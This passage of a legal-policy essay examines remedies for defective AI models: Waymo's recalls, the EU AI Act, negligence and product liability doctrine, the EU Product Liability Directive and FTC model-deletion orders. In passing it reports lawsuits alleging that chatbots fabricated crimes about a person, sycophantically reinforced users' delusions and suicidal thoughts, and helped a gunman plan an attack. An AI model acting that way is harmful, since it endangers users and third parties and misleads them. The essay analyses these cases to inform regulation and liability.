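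Since December 2022, the law has let the FDA approve certain future changes to a device in advance, through a predetermined change control plan. A significant change to a device's software can otherwise require a new FDA review, but a manufacturer with an approved plan can make the listed changes without one if it follows the approved method. Under FDA guidance, a plan for an AI device should describe the planned modifications, include a protocol for making and testing them, and assess their benefits and risks. The protocol covers the data, the retraining method, the test criteria and how updates reach users.

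For example, a manufacturer might expect its X-ray model to perform worse on images from new scanners. Its plan could allow it to retrain on such images, test the retrained model on images it had set aside, and release that model only if it still found a stated share of tumours. The plan reduces the regulatory work needed to retrain and defines success before anyone is under pressure to announce a fix. It doesn't oblige the manufacturer to retrain, and an unforeseen defect may need a change that the plan doesn't cover.

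### Waymo's school bus recall

Waymo, a driverless taxi company, recalled its software in December 2025 because its cars were driving past stopped school buses. When an American school bus flashes its red lights and extends its stop arm, traffic in both directions must often stop because children may be crossing. Waymo reported in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) that its cars stopped or began to stop, but sometimes moved off before the bus had finished its stop.

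The cause was an interaction between two parts of the system. Waymo had designed its cars to avoid obstructing priority vehicles, including buses, and for some time this feature had not caused the problem. A software release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the system predicted the actions of other road users. After that, the system could wrongly classify a Waymo car waiting for a school bus as blocking the bus, and make the car drive on to clear the road.

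Waymo later identified an event on 22 September as the first known case. Its engineers found the cause in October, and on 30 October a safety committee decided to release a fix outside the normal schedule. Between 5 and 17 November Waymo updated all 3,067 affected vehicles so that they no longer prioritised clearing the way over staying stopped for a school bus. Police had issued 12 citations connected with the behaviour, and no collisions had occurred. Waymo's Safety Board decided on a recall only on 2 December, after the repair was complete, and the company filed the report eight days later. Waymo owned every car, so it had no customers to notify.

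The report gives "successful validation" as the reason for releasing the fix but does not describe the tests. It omits the number of simulated or real bus encounters, the failure rate and the threshold for success. It also does not specify whether Waymo retrained a learned component or changed a hand-written rule. NHTSA accepted the recall on this basis. An FDA change plan for a medical device would have required the manufacturer to describe its test method beforehand.

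Ruling out a rare failure takes many tests. If engineers observe no failures in *n* independent encounters, they can be 95% confident only that the true failure rate is below about 3/*n*. To show that a car passes a stopped school bus less than once in 10,000 encounters, Waymo would need about 30,000 encounters without a failure, and those encounters would have to resemble real ones on the road.

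### Whether the behaviour came back

Waymo cars continued to pass school buses in Austin, Texas. School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* reported that the city's school district had counted 24 violations by mid-January 2026 and said some had happened after the November update and the December recall. The district again asked Waymo to stop operating on school-day mornings and afternoons, while students were using school buses.

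One of the later incidents had a different immediate cause. The National Transportation Safety Board's preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), describes it. On 12 January a Waymo car stopped for a bus that was loading students, and the software prompted a remote worker to confirm whether this was a school bus with active signals. The worker answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. The software had detected that the car might need to wait, but Waymo's procedure for resolving the uncertainty produced the same dangerous result.

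On 6 November 2026 NHTSA opened a recall query into 2,895 Waymo vehicles to determine whether the repair was adequate. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026) reports that most of the incidents NHTSA identified happened after 17 November 2025, the day Waymo said it had finished the update. Waymo says it has received no citations since March. NHTSA will also examine what caused the later incidents, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026).

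The fix may have had some effect even though most of the incidents came after it, because the faulty release had been in wide use for only about two months before the repair, while the period after it lasted nearly a year. Suppose investigators had counted 20 incidents in the two months before the repair and 30 in the ten months after it. Sixty per cent would have come after the repair, but the monthly rate would have fallen from ten to three. The total number of incidents is not public, so outsiders cannot calculate the real rates.

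Whether the repair succeeded also depends on how one defines the defect. The November update may have fixed the software's error in classifying the car as blocking the bus, but it did not fix the broader problem of driving past stopped school buses. The broader definition makes more sense for public safety, because a child crossing the road faces the same danger whatever the cause. A chatbot's developer faces the same choice when deciding whether to test only for the story about Holmen or for invented crimes in general.

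Before it decided on the recall, Waymo considered how often human drivers pass school buses. Human drivers commit the vast majority of the thousands of violations recorded in Austin, according to School Bus Fleet. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) quotes the company's chief safety officer as saying that its cars had 12 times fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians than human drivers, but that it should still recognise when their behaviour ought to be better. This comparison is relevant to whether a city should allow driverless taxis at all, but much less so to whether Waymo should repair a known fault, since the repair would make a safe car safer. Similarly, a chatbot's overall accuracy is a weak argument against correcting a specific harmful tendency.

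### Restricting use until a repair is ready

Waymo followed a different sequence in its freeway recalls, restricting driving first and updating the software later. In April and May 2026 its cars repeatedly drove into freeway construction zones, including seven in the San Francisco Bay Area on 18 May. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), the software sometimes failed to recognise a construction zone, or gave more weight to avoiding other hazards. Waymo restricted freeway driving while it looked for the causes. It began installing new software on 16 June and resumed freeway service on 25 June. By 29 June every car capable of driverless operation had the update. The recall covered 3,871 vehicles.

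The update was meant to help the cars recognize construction zones, give those zones more weight against other hazards and slow a car when it might be inside one. Yet Rivers (2026) reported in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* that Waymo recorded 11 further incidents involving closed lanes between 1 October and 9 November. Nobody was hurt. California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred the cars from the state's freeways, citing recurring entries into active construction zones, and Waymo then suspended freeway trips nationwide. Its new recall covered all 4,488 of its vehicles. Waymo was still working on a permanent remedy, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026).

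The November incidents may have had different technical causes from those in the spring, but Waymo had returned the cars to freeways after a repair that did not reliably keep them out of closed lanes. Keeping the cars off freeways was cruder than a software fix but dependable, because a car that is not on a freeway cannot enter a closed freeway lane. Waymo took a similar approach to flooded roads earlier in 2026. NHTSA recorded tighter weather limits and updated maps as an interim remedy while the company developed a permanent one.

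This practice gives developers an option between leaving a defective model in service and retraining it at once. A developer that finds its model giving dangerous medical advice could block medical questions for everyone until it has tested a repair. Users would lose the good medical answers along with the bad ones, and that loss would grow every week, which gives the developer a reason to find a lasting repair. Meanwhile, a regulator would have time to see whether fine-tuning is enough before demanding a new model.

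A restriction also needs a rule for when it ends. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) surveyed 40 AI governance instruments in the United States, Europe, China, Korea and Vietnam. Seven contained binding requirements on stopping a system, and none fully specified when operation could resume. Without such a rule, a developer may lift a restriction after a repair has passed only the developer's own undisclosed tests.

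### Withdrawal, recall and corrective action under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act applies the product safety terms "withdrawal" and "recall" to AI. Withdrawal is any measure to prevent an AI system in the supply chain from being made available on the market. Recall is any measure to return a system to its provider, take it out of service or disable its use after it has reached deployers, the organisations and professionals that use it. A provider that runs a system on its own servers could therefore recall it by switching it off.

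Under Article 20 of the EU AI Act, a provider of a high-risk system, such as one that screens job applicants or assesses creditworthiness, must act immediately if it has reason to think that the system does not conform to the Act. It must bring the system into conformity, withdraw it, disable it or recall it, "as appropriate". Authorities can order these steps if the provider does not act. The article does not mention retraining, and in many cases a provider could restore conformity with a filter or fine-tuning.

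Retraining could become hard to avoid if the training data itself breaches the law. Article 10 of the EU AI Act requires the data for a high-risk system to be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, free of errors. Suppose a company finds that its hiring model marks down women because its training examples came almost entirely from men. A filter could adjust the scores, but the model would still have been trained on non-compliant data. The company would arguably have to retrain it on better data or take it off the market. A regulator might accept fine-tuning on a balanced dataset if tests showed that the bias was gone, but neither the Act nor any court has settled the point.

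None of this binds providers yet. Lawmakers have delayed the duties for high-risk systems until 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the type of system (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026, *Regulating AI Agents*). Even then, the duties mostly won't apply to ordinary chatbots, because general conversation is not on the Act's list of high-risk uses.

Article 93 deals with general-purpose models, the kind behind ChatGPT. Where "necessary and appropriate", the European Commission may request that a provider:

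- comply with its duties under the Act, such as keeping technical documentation;
- implement mitigation measures, if an evaluation has raised serious and substantiated concern about a systemic risk at EU level;
- restrict the model's availability, withdraw it or recall it.

Before making a request, the Commission may open a structured dialogue with the provider. If a provider of a systemic-risk model offers a mitigation in that dialogue, the Commission can make it legally binding. A provider that refuses a request can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

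The Commission could probably request retraining as a mitigation measure, since the text does not limit what mitigation may involve. It would have to explain why a filter, fine-tuning or a restriction on use would not reduce the risk enough, and would need some evidence that a retrained model would be safer. The Commission could more easily restrict the model until the provider had shown that the risk was acceptable. The provider would then choose the method, and might retrain if nothing else passed the tests.

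Holmen's complaint would probably not reach that threshold, because a false accusation against one man, though grave for him, is not a systemic risk at EU level. The Commission would have a stronger case if it could show that a widely used model was inventing crimes about many people.

The Commission has held these enforcement powers since 2 August 2026. As of early December, it does not appear to have publicly asked any provider to implement mitigations or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model under Article 93. The US government's suspension of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 was based on export controls, as Perez explains, so it is not a precedent for product recall. We therefore do not yet know how the Commission would weigh the cost of retraining against a systemic risk.

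### Where the comparison with products breaks down

Recall law treats repair as the normal remedy, which relies on being able to fix one part of a product without changing the others. A mechanic can replace a faulty brake hose, for example, after testing the new one on a bench, and the steering stays the same. A language model has no separate part that contains its tendency to invent crimes. Fine-tuning against that tendency changes weights that also affect other answers, so the model might begin to refuse questions about real convictions. Waymo's school bus fault was similar, even though the system had distinct functions. An improvement in prediction disrupted a yielding feature that had worked before.

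A repair to a model therefore needs broader testing than a repair to a brake hose. The tests have to cover the original defect, variations on it, and abilities the repair was not meant to change. Full retraining does not reduce the amount of testing needed.

The product may also be hard to define. Gardhouse and colleagues argue that the AI Act tacitly assumes that systems have clear boundaries when they enter use and fairly stable risks afterwards. They consider this assumption fragile for AI agents, which pursue goals over many steps with little supervision. An agent might cause harm through a combination of its model, its instructions and a tool supplied by another company. If the fault lay in the permissions the tool gave it, retraining the model would be a poor remedy. Similarly, a better school bus detector would not have corrected the remote worker's answer in Austin.

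A recall's value depends even more on control over copies. Waymo could update its whole fleet in 12 days because it owned every car. A developer that serves a model only from its own computers has at least as much control, and can replace the model for all users without their having to do anything. In this respect, recalling a hosted model is easier than recalling ordinary cars, whose owners may ignore the notice.

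A developer that releases downloadable weights, as Google does with Gemma, can publish a corrected version and warn users about the old one, but it has no practical way to disable every copy. The legal scholar Christina Lee has compared orders to delete a model to product recalls, but an order against the developer does not affect copies on other people's computers. Retraining helps only the users who switch to the new version. Anyone who wants the harmful behaviour can keep the old one, so even a perfect replacement may prevent little harm if the defect is a dangerous ability.

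## Tort law on the duty to repair or warn

A person injured by a defective model can sue the developer without waiting for a regulator to act. The claim would be in tort, the branch of law that compensates people for wrongfully caused harm. Courts usually award money and rarely order a manufacturer to change its product. Tort law therefore influences repair decisions indirectly, because a developer that leaves a defect in place may have to pay for harm that a repair would have prevented.

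### The barge without a bargee

American lawyers often explain negligence, the failure to take reasonable care, with a formula from a court case about a harbour accident. In January 1944 a tug's crew readjusted the mooring lines of some barges in New York. Six barges soon broke adrift, and one, the *Anna C*, hit a tanker whose propeller tore a hole in the barge. It sank with its cargo of flour. Two tugs had pumps that could have kept it afloat, but nobody knew it was leaking because the bargee in charge had left the evening before.

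In the Second Circuit's *United States v. Carroll Towing Co.* (1947), Judge Learned Hand had to decide whether a barge owner was partly to blame for its own loss. He reasoned that an owner's duty to take a precaution depends on the probability of an accident (P), the size of the resulting loss (L) and the burden of the precaution (B). An owner who omits the precaution is negligent if B is less than P × L.

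Judge Hand held that even a properly moored barge might need a bargee on board. He required one only during daylight working hours, when crews were constantly moving barges around a crowded wartime harbour, and left open whether the owner needed one at night. He was therefore comparing the burden and benefit of each added precaution, rather than of the owner's precautions as a whole.

Some invented figures show why this matters. Suppose an owner with no precautions expects to lose $10,000 a year.

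| Precaution added | Yearly cost | Expected loss before | Expected loss after | Loss avoided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stronger mooring lines | $1,000 | $10,000 | $4,000 | $6,000 |
| Bargee by day | $1,500 | $4,000 | $1,000 | $3,000 |
| Bargee by night | $1,200 | $1,000 | $600 | $400 |
| All three | $3,700 | $10,000 | $600 | $9,400 |

A reasonable owner would stop after the first two precautions because the night bargee costs three times what he saves, even though all three together cost $3,700 and avoid $9,400 of losses. An owner who had bought only the mooring lines could not defend itself by pointing out that they had removed most of the risk, because the day bargee would still be worth paying for.

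Hand also held the barge's owner responsible only for the loss that the bargee would have prevented if he had been aboard. The tug's crew would have ignored any protest about the mooring lines, so the barges would have broken loose anyway. But a bargee could have found the leak and called for help. The owner therefore recovered all its damages for the collision but only two thirds of its damages for the sinking.

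Retraining calls for the same comparison. If a filter already stops most of a chatbot's dangerous medical advice, retraining can prevent only the harm that still gets through, though that harm may justify a further repair. Retraining that would reproduce the defect fails that comparison even if it is cheap.

The burden of a precaution includes more than money. Hand remarked that a barge must not be the bargee's prison, since he had to go ashore sometimes. For a model, the burden includes the useful answers users would lose and the new faults the repair might introduce. Ramakrishnan, in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), prefers negligence to other forms of liability for general-purpose models partly because it takes more account of benefits to people other than the developer.

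### Gross disproportion

British safety law favours precaution in this comparison in some cases. In *Edwards v. National Coal Board* (1949), a miner was killed when an unsupported side of an underground road fell on him. Mining legislation required the Board to make the roof and sides secure unless this was not reasonably practicable. In the Court of Appeal, Lord Justice Asquith said the employer had to weigh the risk against the money, time and trouble needed to avert it. The employer escaped liability only if it proved a "gross disproportion" between the two, with the risk insignificant by comparison.

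Under Hand's formula, a precaution is required if its burden (B) is less than the probability of harm (P) times the size of the loss (L). Under Asquith's test, it is required unless B exceeds P × L by a wide margin. That margin can be written as B > k × P × L, where k is greater than one, but the court gave no value for k. The night bargee, who costs three times the expected loss he prevents, would not be required under Hand's formula but might be under Asquith's test. Asquith's test also puts the burden of proof on the defendant, whereas in an ordinary negligence case the claimant must show that the defendant should have done more.

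One reason for the tilt is that the people who bear the risk often have no say in it, while the organisation that creates the risk controls the evidence of its size. This reasoning fits a developer that holds the records of what its model has told users. But a high k can make a company spend heavily to prevent little harm when the same money would prevent more elsewhere.

Someone suing a chatbot's developer could not rely directly on *Edwards*, because it interpreted a statutory duty to miners, but lawmakers could adopt its standard for models. The European governments' May 2026 draft on sensitive data takes a similar approach by making an exception for "manifestly disproportionate" effort.

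### A retrained model as an alternative design

Claimants can also sue over the product itself, under product liability. Sharkey (2024), in *Products Liability for Artificial Intelligence*, explains that US law distinguishes three kinds of defect. An item has a manufacturing defect if it differs from its blueprint, as when a bottle has a hairline crack. It has a design defect if the blueprint itself is unreasonably dangerous, and a warning defect if consumers aren't told about a risk that isn't obvious.

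A harmful tendency in a model is most naturally classed as a design defect, because every copy of the weights has it. A claimant might instead argue that it is a manufacturing defect because the developer never intended the model to behave that way. The label matters because a manufacturer is liable for a manufacturing defect even if it took all reasonable care, whereas for design defects most US courts weigh the design's risks against its usefulness.

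The Restatement (Third) of Torts, an influential but non-binding summary of US law, requires the claimant to identify a reasonable alternative design that would have reduced the risk while keeping the product's benefits. According to Sharkey, few courts have adopted this demanding test, but evidence of a safer alternative also helps a claimant under the ordinary test, which weighs a product's risk against its usefulness.

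A retrained model could in principle serve as the alternative design, but this is hard to prove if nobody has trained the model. The claimant has to show how a product that doesn't exist would behave, including whether it would still be useful, and cannot spend hundreds of millions of dollars to train it and find out. A filter, a fine-tuned version or an earlier release is a much better candidate, because an expert can run it on the conversations in the case and compare the answers. Full retraining also becomes easier to propose once a developer has trained a successor without the defect.

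Developers may object that this analysis does not suit language models. As the National Law Review describes the argument, nobody can trace a particular output to a particular piece of programming, so nobody can say which design choice to change. This makes the defect hard to explain, but a claimant does not always need to explain it. If a filter would have blocked the dangerous answer, the developer had a safer design available, whether or not anyone understood the weights.

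Ramakrishnan would remove much of this difficulty by adding a "malfunction" rule to negligence law. A claimant could go before a jury without further evidence of carelessness if the model behaved much as a person does in committing a crime or an intentional wrong, or if it clearly fell short of legitimate expectations of safety. He would also let people recover for economic or emotional injury when the model's behaviour closely resembles serious human wrongdoing. That might help Holmen, since product liability mainly covers physical injury and property damage. Under present law, defamation suits his case better.

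If a developer has already built a repair but not released it, the relevant burden is only that of releasing it sooner. Suppose a developer finishes a fine-tuned version in July that no longer gives a certain piece of dangerous medical advice, but holds it for a product launch in October. In September, a user follows that advice from the old model and is hospitalised. The burden of releasing the new version earlier might be substantial if tests were still incomplete or it gave other bad advice, but the delay would be hard to defend if the developer was only waiting for the launch.

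Under Rule 407 of the US Federal Rules of Evidence, a claimant generally cannot use a repair made after an injury to prove negligence or a defect. If the defendant disputes that a precaution was feasible, a court may admit the repair to show that it was. The rule is meant to keep fear of litigation from discouraging repairs. It gives little protection to the developer in the example, whose repair existed before the user was hurt.

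### Duties after sale

Courts usually judge a design as of the time the manufacturer sold or distributed the product. If a danger comes to light later, section 10 of the Restatement provides for a duty to warn when four conditions are met:

1. The seller is aware, or ought to be aware, that the product seriously endangers people or property.
2. The seller can identify the people it might warn and can reasonably assume that they are unaware of the risk.
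3. The seller can communicate the warning effectively, and those people can act on it.
4. The risk is great enough to justify the burden of warning.

A developer that runs a chatbot for registered users can often meet the second and third conditions more easily than the maker of a lawnmower sold for cash. The developer knows who has an account and can show users a message before their next conversation. A developer of downloadable weights may not know who is using them.

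The condition about what a seller should know matters because, as Ramakrishnan warns, the prospect of liability can discourage leading developers from investigating and disclosing poorly understood risks. Sharkey is more optimistic and argues that lawsuits bring out information and push manufacturers to keep monitoring their products. Section 10 reduces the incentive to stay ignorant, but a claimant still has to show that a reasonable developer would have looked for the defect, which is hard when only the developer knows what its internal tests could have found.

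The duty to recall is far narrower. Under section 11, a seller is liable for failing to recall a product only if a government directive specifically requires the recall or the seller voluntarily undertakes one, and the seller then fails to act reasonably. A manufacturer that starts a voluntary recall and handles it unreasonably can therefore be liable where one that did nothing would not be. Bexis, who writes for a defence-side blog on drug and medical device litigation, lists dozens of decisions rejecting a wider duty, for products from toasters to forklifts. Some states, such as Illinois, also reject a general duty to warn after sale.

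In *Adams v. Genie Industries* (2010), New York's highest court declined to create a duty to recall or retrofit a lift. The claimant argued for a recall on the same grounds as his claim that the manufacturer should never have sold the lift in that form, so a separate duty would have added nothing. That reasoning is less persuasive for a defect nobody could have found before release, because the claimant may then have no good claim about the original sale.

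In *Ramirez v. Plough* (1993), California's Supreme Court held that an aspirin manufacturer was not liable for failing to withdraw the drug after a child who took it suffered severe brain damage. Some studies had linked aspirin to Reye's syndrome, a rare disease, but the FDA wanted further research and considered warnings adequate in the meantime. The court gave serious weight to that judgment. It also held that the manufacturer did not have to provide the warning in Spanish, although the child's mother could read only Spanish and the warning was in English. A warning can therefore be legally sufficient even if the person who needs it can't read it.

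The Restatement gives two reasons for leaving recalls to regulators. A duty to recall products after every safety improvement would impose incalculable costs on manufacturers, and agencies are better able than courts to gather data on the consequences. The first reason has some force for AI, because developers release new models every few months and each improvement could become an argument for recalling the previous model. The second is weaker because, although the FDA had studied aspirin, no US agency has a general power to recall chatbots or a comparable body of evidence about them.

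Section 11 also assumes that the product has left the manufacturer's hands. A developer that hosts a model on its own computers, however, supplies it again with every conversation. A claimant could therefore argue that the developer has the ordinary duty not to supply a product it knows to be dangerous, and that rules about finding and retrieving old products are irrelevant. Courts have not settled this. The argument would not work for weights that someone downloaded before the developer discovered the defect.

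### The German care beds

German law has a broader duty to deal with dangers after sale, but it often does not require the manufacturer to pay for the repair. In one case, a care insurance fund had supplied electrically adjustable beds to people receiving care at home. After safety authorities identified risks of fire and entrapment, the fund had the beds retrofitted and sued the manufacturer for the cost. The Federal Court of Justice rejected the claim in December 2008.

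The court said that tort law requires a manufacturer to do what is necessary to protect people from danger, and that a warning or a call to stop using the product may be enough. Giving the buyer a product worth its price is a matter for the contract of sale. The insurance fund knew about the danger and could arrange the retrofit, so tort law did not require the manufacturer to pay for it.

But the court recognised that a manufacturer may have to do more if users cannot judge the danger even after a clear warning, or if they are likely to ignore the warning and endanger others. Either could happen with a chatbot. A notice that a model sometimes gives false medical advice does not help a patient recognise which advice is false, and a notice that the model should not have given instructions for a weapon will not deter a user who wants them. In these cases the German approach supports changing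 the product or restricting its use, but it doesn't require full retraining if a lesser measure would remove the danger.

### Software updates under the EU directive

The European Union's new Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) covers products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. A product is defective if it does not provide the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. The claimant must prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them, but does not have to prove carelessness. Some presumptions help the claimant meet this burden. The developer cannot defend itself merely by showing that a repair would have cost more than the expected harm, because liability does not depend on carelessness.

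The directive expressly includes software. Izquierdo Grau (2026), in *Manufacturer's liability for continuous product learning*, doubts whether this covers a chatbot that a company offers as an online service and that does not control the safety of a physical product. That seems too narrow, because the directive's preamble includes software supplied as a service. He is more convincing when he notes that information itself is not a product. A developer could argue that bad medical advice is information, much like an error in an online newspaper. The claimant would reply that the defect is in the software that generated the advice.

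The most important provision for repairs is Article 11. A manufacturer can normally escape liability by showing that the defect probably did not exist when it put the product on the market. It cannot do so if the defect results from a software update within its control, or from the lack of such an update when one was necessary to maintain safety. A manufacturer has control if it can supply updates itself or through someone else. The directive makes manufacturers liable for some of the harm that follows when they don't issue updates, but does not itself oblige them to issue any.

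A developer that hosts its own model has this control. If it has a tested repair but leaves the defective version running, it will find it hard to argue that the defect arose too late to be its responsibility. A developer has a stronger argument if it has published corrected weights and a company that downloaded the old version has not installed them, because the preamble gives an owner's failure to install an update as an example of something beyond the manufacturer's control.

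Under Article 7, a product is not defective solely because a better product, or an update, is already on the market or comes later. A claimant would need to show that the old model was less safe than people could expect, perhaps because the developer knew that it gave dangerous advice and had a reliable way to stop it. European scholars disagree about the benchmark. Izquierdo Grau cites some who would ask whether the manufacturer had a reasonable alternative and one who would ask whether the product substantially reduces risk compared with a person doing the same task. Under the second approach, the developer of a model that outperformed human advisers might escape liability even if a cheap repair was available.

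The directive also addresses products that continue to learn after release, a category Izquierdo Grau associates with generative AI. But most chatbots' weights do not change as people use them, so the provision on updates will usually matter more. Izquierdo Grau adds that the ten-year limit on liability restarts after a substantial modification. A major retraining might restart the limit, which gives developers a small reason to prefer less extensive repairs.

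Anyone who suffers damage covered by the directive can claim, whether or not they used the product. The directive covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property and the loss of some data. It does not cover injury to reputation, so Holmen could claim under it only if the false accusation had caused a medically recognised psychological condition.

### Whether a chatbot is a product

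Product liability in the United States depends on whether software counts as a product, a question that the new European directive largely answers. American courts long treated software as a service. *AI-Based Technologies and Products Liability Law* (McWaters and Stubblefield, 2026) describes how courts began to reconsider in suits against social media companies. In 2023 a California state court held that the platforms were not products but let negligence claims continue, while a federal court in the same state found that some of their functions were similar enough to physical goods to support product claims.

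Megan Garcia brought the first prominent case about a chatbot after her son, Sewell Setzer, died by suicide. He had started using Character.AI, an app for talking to fictional characters, shortly after he turned 14. In May 2025, Judge Anne Conway of the Middle District of Florida allowed most of the claims in *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc.* to proceed. Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide* quotes her conclusion that the app was a product so far as the claims arose from its defects "rather than ideas or expressions within the app".

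Conway also found that Garcia had adequately alleged a duty of care. If, as alleged, the companies knew of the danger, released the app anyway and could control the risk, they had to reduce it or make sure that sufficient precautions protected others. The duty does not require a particular method, so a developer could meet it with an age limit or a filter if either worked well enough.

Under Conway's distinction between the app and its ideas, a missing age check or emergency cut-off clearly concerns the app. A tendency to encourage self-harm comes from the model's weights, but users encounter it as words, which a developer can describe as expression. Claimants who rely on *Garcia* therefore have a reason to focus on features outside the model, and courts may hear more about missing filters than about failures to retrain.

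The decision is a weak precedent. Conway was ruling on whether the case could continue, and she had to assume Garcia's allegations were true. She refused to certify an immediate appeal. Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos Can Navigate Product Liability Claims* reports that the parties settled before the court reached the merits, and describes the question of product status as still open. The order's wording was firmer than that, but the description is right in practice, since no jury or appeal court ever considered the issue. FIRE, a free speech organisation, says in its case summary *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc* that Conway made only a cursory analysis before declining to hold that the chatbot's output was speech.

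Later cases do not appear to have settled the matter. In February 2026 a California court coordinated twelve suits against OpenAI, according to the National Law Review. The claimants allege that ChatGPT's sycophantic design reinforced delusions and suicidal thoughts. In April a federal judge let the estate of Stein-Erik Soelberg, who killed his mother and himself, continue its suit against OpenAI, but the dispute was about a parallel case in state court, according to The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can't pull plug on family's suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*. Eight state attorneys general filed further suits against OpenAI in October, Bernard and Hendrix (2026) reported in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*.

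AI companies still dispute that product liability applies to chatbots. Google argues that a chatbot's changing outputs are not suited to product liability, in a motion described in Mealey's *Product Liability, UCL Claims Unsupported In Chatbot Suit, Google Says* (2026). OpenAI has asked a Florida federal court to dismiss three suits over a mass shooting at Florida State University, arguing that ChatGPT is not a product, according to Law360's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*. Even if the companies win this argument, they will still face negligence claims, which do not require a product. McWaters and Stubblefield note that in March 2026 a jury found Instagram and YouTube liable for negligent design and operation.

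### Warning users about a danger to other people

Disclosure is usually the cheapest remedy, and sometimes a warning to one person protects another. The aspirin label in *Ramirez*, for example, warned parents about a danger to their children. Similarly, a hospital that learns of a fault in its diagnostic model can protect patients by no longer relying on the model, even if the patients never hear about the fault. A developer can therefore argue that it has met its duty once it has warned the people who control how the model is used.

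OpenAI makes a related argument in the Florida shooting litigation. According to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*, the company argues that it could not have foreseen the gunman's plans and had no duty to give a warning that might have stopped him. This argument has some merit. A developer cannot warn everyone on a campus that an unidentified user may be dangerous, and a duty to report every alarming conversation would lead developers to report many harmless people to the police.

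The argument that OpenAI could not have warned the victims applies only to the claim that it should have warned someone. Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit* reports a victim's widow's claim that ChatGPT helped the gunman plan the attack. If that is true and a reasonable change to the model would have prevented it from helping, the impossibility of warning the victims strengthens the case for repair. Under the Restatement's commentary on design, a manufacturer that can reasonably design a risk out of a product should generally do so rather than give a warning that leaves much of the risk in place.

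The law has long protected people who never bought the product. Sharkey traces this to *MacPherson v. Buick* (1916), which opened the way for a pedestrian hit by a defective car to sue the manufacturer. A notice to the driver might not protect that pedestrian, because the driver could ignore it and the pedestrian would have no chance to read it or refuse the risk.

A warning is least useful when the defect affects the user's judgment. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Lawsuit Against OpenAI for Allegedly Fueling User's Delusions* (2026) describes a suit by a woman who says her former boyfriend harassed her after GPT-4o had fed his delusions. If her account is right, warning him that the chatbot can make mistakes would have done little, because he believed what it told him. A warning to her might have helped, but only if OpenAI had known that he was a danger to her. The California Supreme Court placed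 a similar duty on psychotherapists in *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976), holding that they must take reasonable steps to protect a person whom a patient seriously threatens. That duty rests on the relationship between therapist and patient, and a chatbot's developer would deny having such a relationship with its users.

Holmen's case is simpler because the harm comes from what readers believe about him. A notice might discharge the developer's duty if it reached every reader and made them disbelieve the story. Neither ChatGPT's general notice nor a message to Holmen could do that. OpenAI could have protected him only by stopping the model from repeating the accusation.

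## Orders by regulators and courts to delete or change models

Tort courts mostly award money after harm has happened, but some regulators and at least one court have ordered a company to destroy a model or to stop keeping certain content in it. The longest series of such orders comes from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency. In most of its cases the company had obtained or kept data unlawfully, and few cases concerned harmful behavior by the model itself. The orders are therefore better evidence of how a regulator treats unlawfully held data than of how it would treat a chatbot that falsely accuses people of crimes.

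### The Federal Trade Commission's orders

*The Deletion Remedy* (Wilf-Townsend, 2025) traces model deletion orders to the case of Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy. The company harvested data from tens of millions of Facebook users through an app, after falsely telling users it would not collect identifying information. It then trained algorithms on the data to target advertisements. In November 2019 the FTC gave it ten days to delete the data and "any algorithms or equations, that originated, in whole or in part," from them.

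The phrase "in whole or in part" meant that Cambridge Analytica had to delete an algorithm even if the unlawful data had contributed very little to it. Nobody contested this wording. According to the Benton Institute, the company had filed for bankruptcy in 2018 and never answered the complaint. The FTC noted in its opinion that the app's developer, Aleksandr Kogan, and the company's former chief executive, Alexander Nix, settled separately and accepted a similar duty.

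The next order was against Everalbum, which was still in business. The company ran Ever, a photo storage app, and trained face recognition software on its users' pictures. The FTC alleged that Everalbum had misled users about whether face recognition was on by default and had broken its promise to delete users' photos when they closed their accounts. Everalbum settled in 2021 without admitting or denying the allegations, according to Akin Gump's *FTC Requires Company to Delete Proprietary Algorithm as Penalty for Alleged Misuse*.

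Everalbum's duty to delete models was wider than its duty to delete data. According to the JOLT Digest, it had to delete the photos of people who had deactivated their accounts, and face data from people who had not agreed to face recognition. But the FTC also required it to delete any model "developed in whole or in part using" biometric information from the app's users, which appears to include a model trained partly on the faces of people who had agreed. Everalbum could presumably have trained a new model on those people's photos alone. Such an order does not require retraining, but a company may need to retrain to keep offering its product.

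Wilf-Townsend collects the FTC's orders up to January 2025. The main ones, with one case in which the agency held back, are these:

| Case | Alleged wrong | What the company had to do about models |
|---|---|---|
| Cambridge Analytica (2019) | Deceiving Facebook users about data collection | Delete algorithms derived from the data |
| Everalbum (2021) | Deceiving users about face recognition and deletion | Delete models developed from users' biometric data |
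| WW/Kurbo (2022) | Collecting children's data unlawfully through a weight-loss app | Delete models developed from the data |
| Ring (2023) | Mishandling customers' video recordings | Delete models developed from reviewing the recordings, unless technically infeasible |
| Edmodo (2023) | Collecting children's data unlawfully through an education service | Delete models developed from the data |
| Amazon Alexa (2023) | Keeping children's voice recordings and deceiving parents about deletion | Keep existing models, but train no new ones on recordings due for deletion |
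| Rite Aid (2023, final order 2024) | Using biased face recognition that misidentified customers as criminals | Delete models derived from customers' photos and videos |
| Avast (2024) | Selling browsing data after promising to block tracking | Delete models developed from the data |

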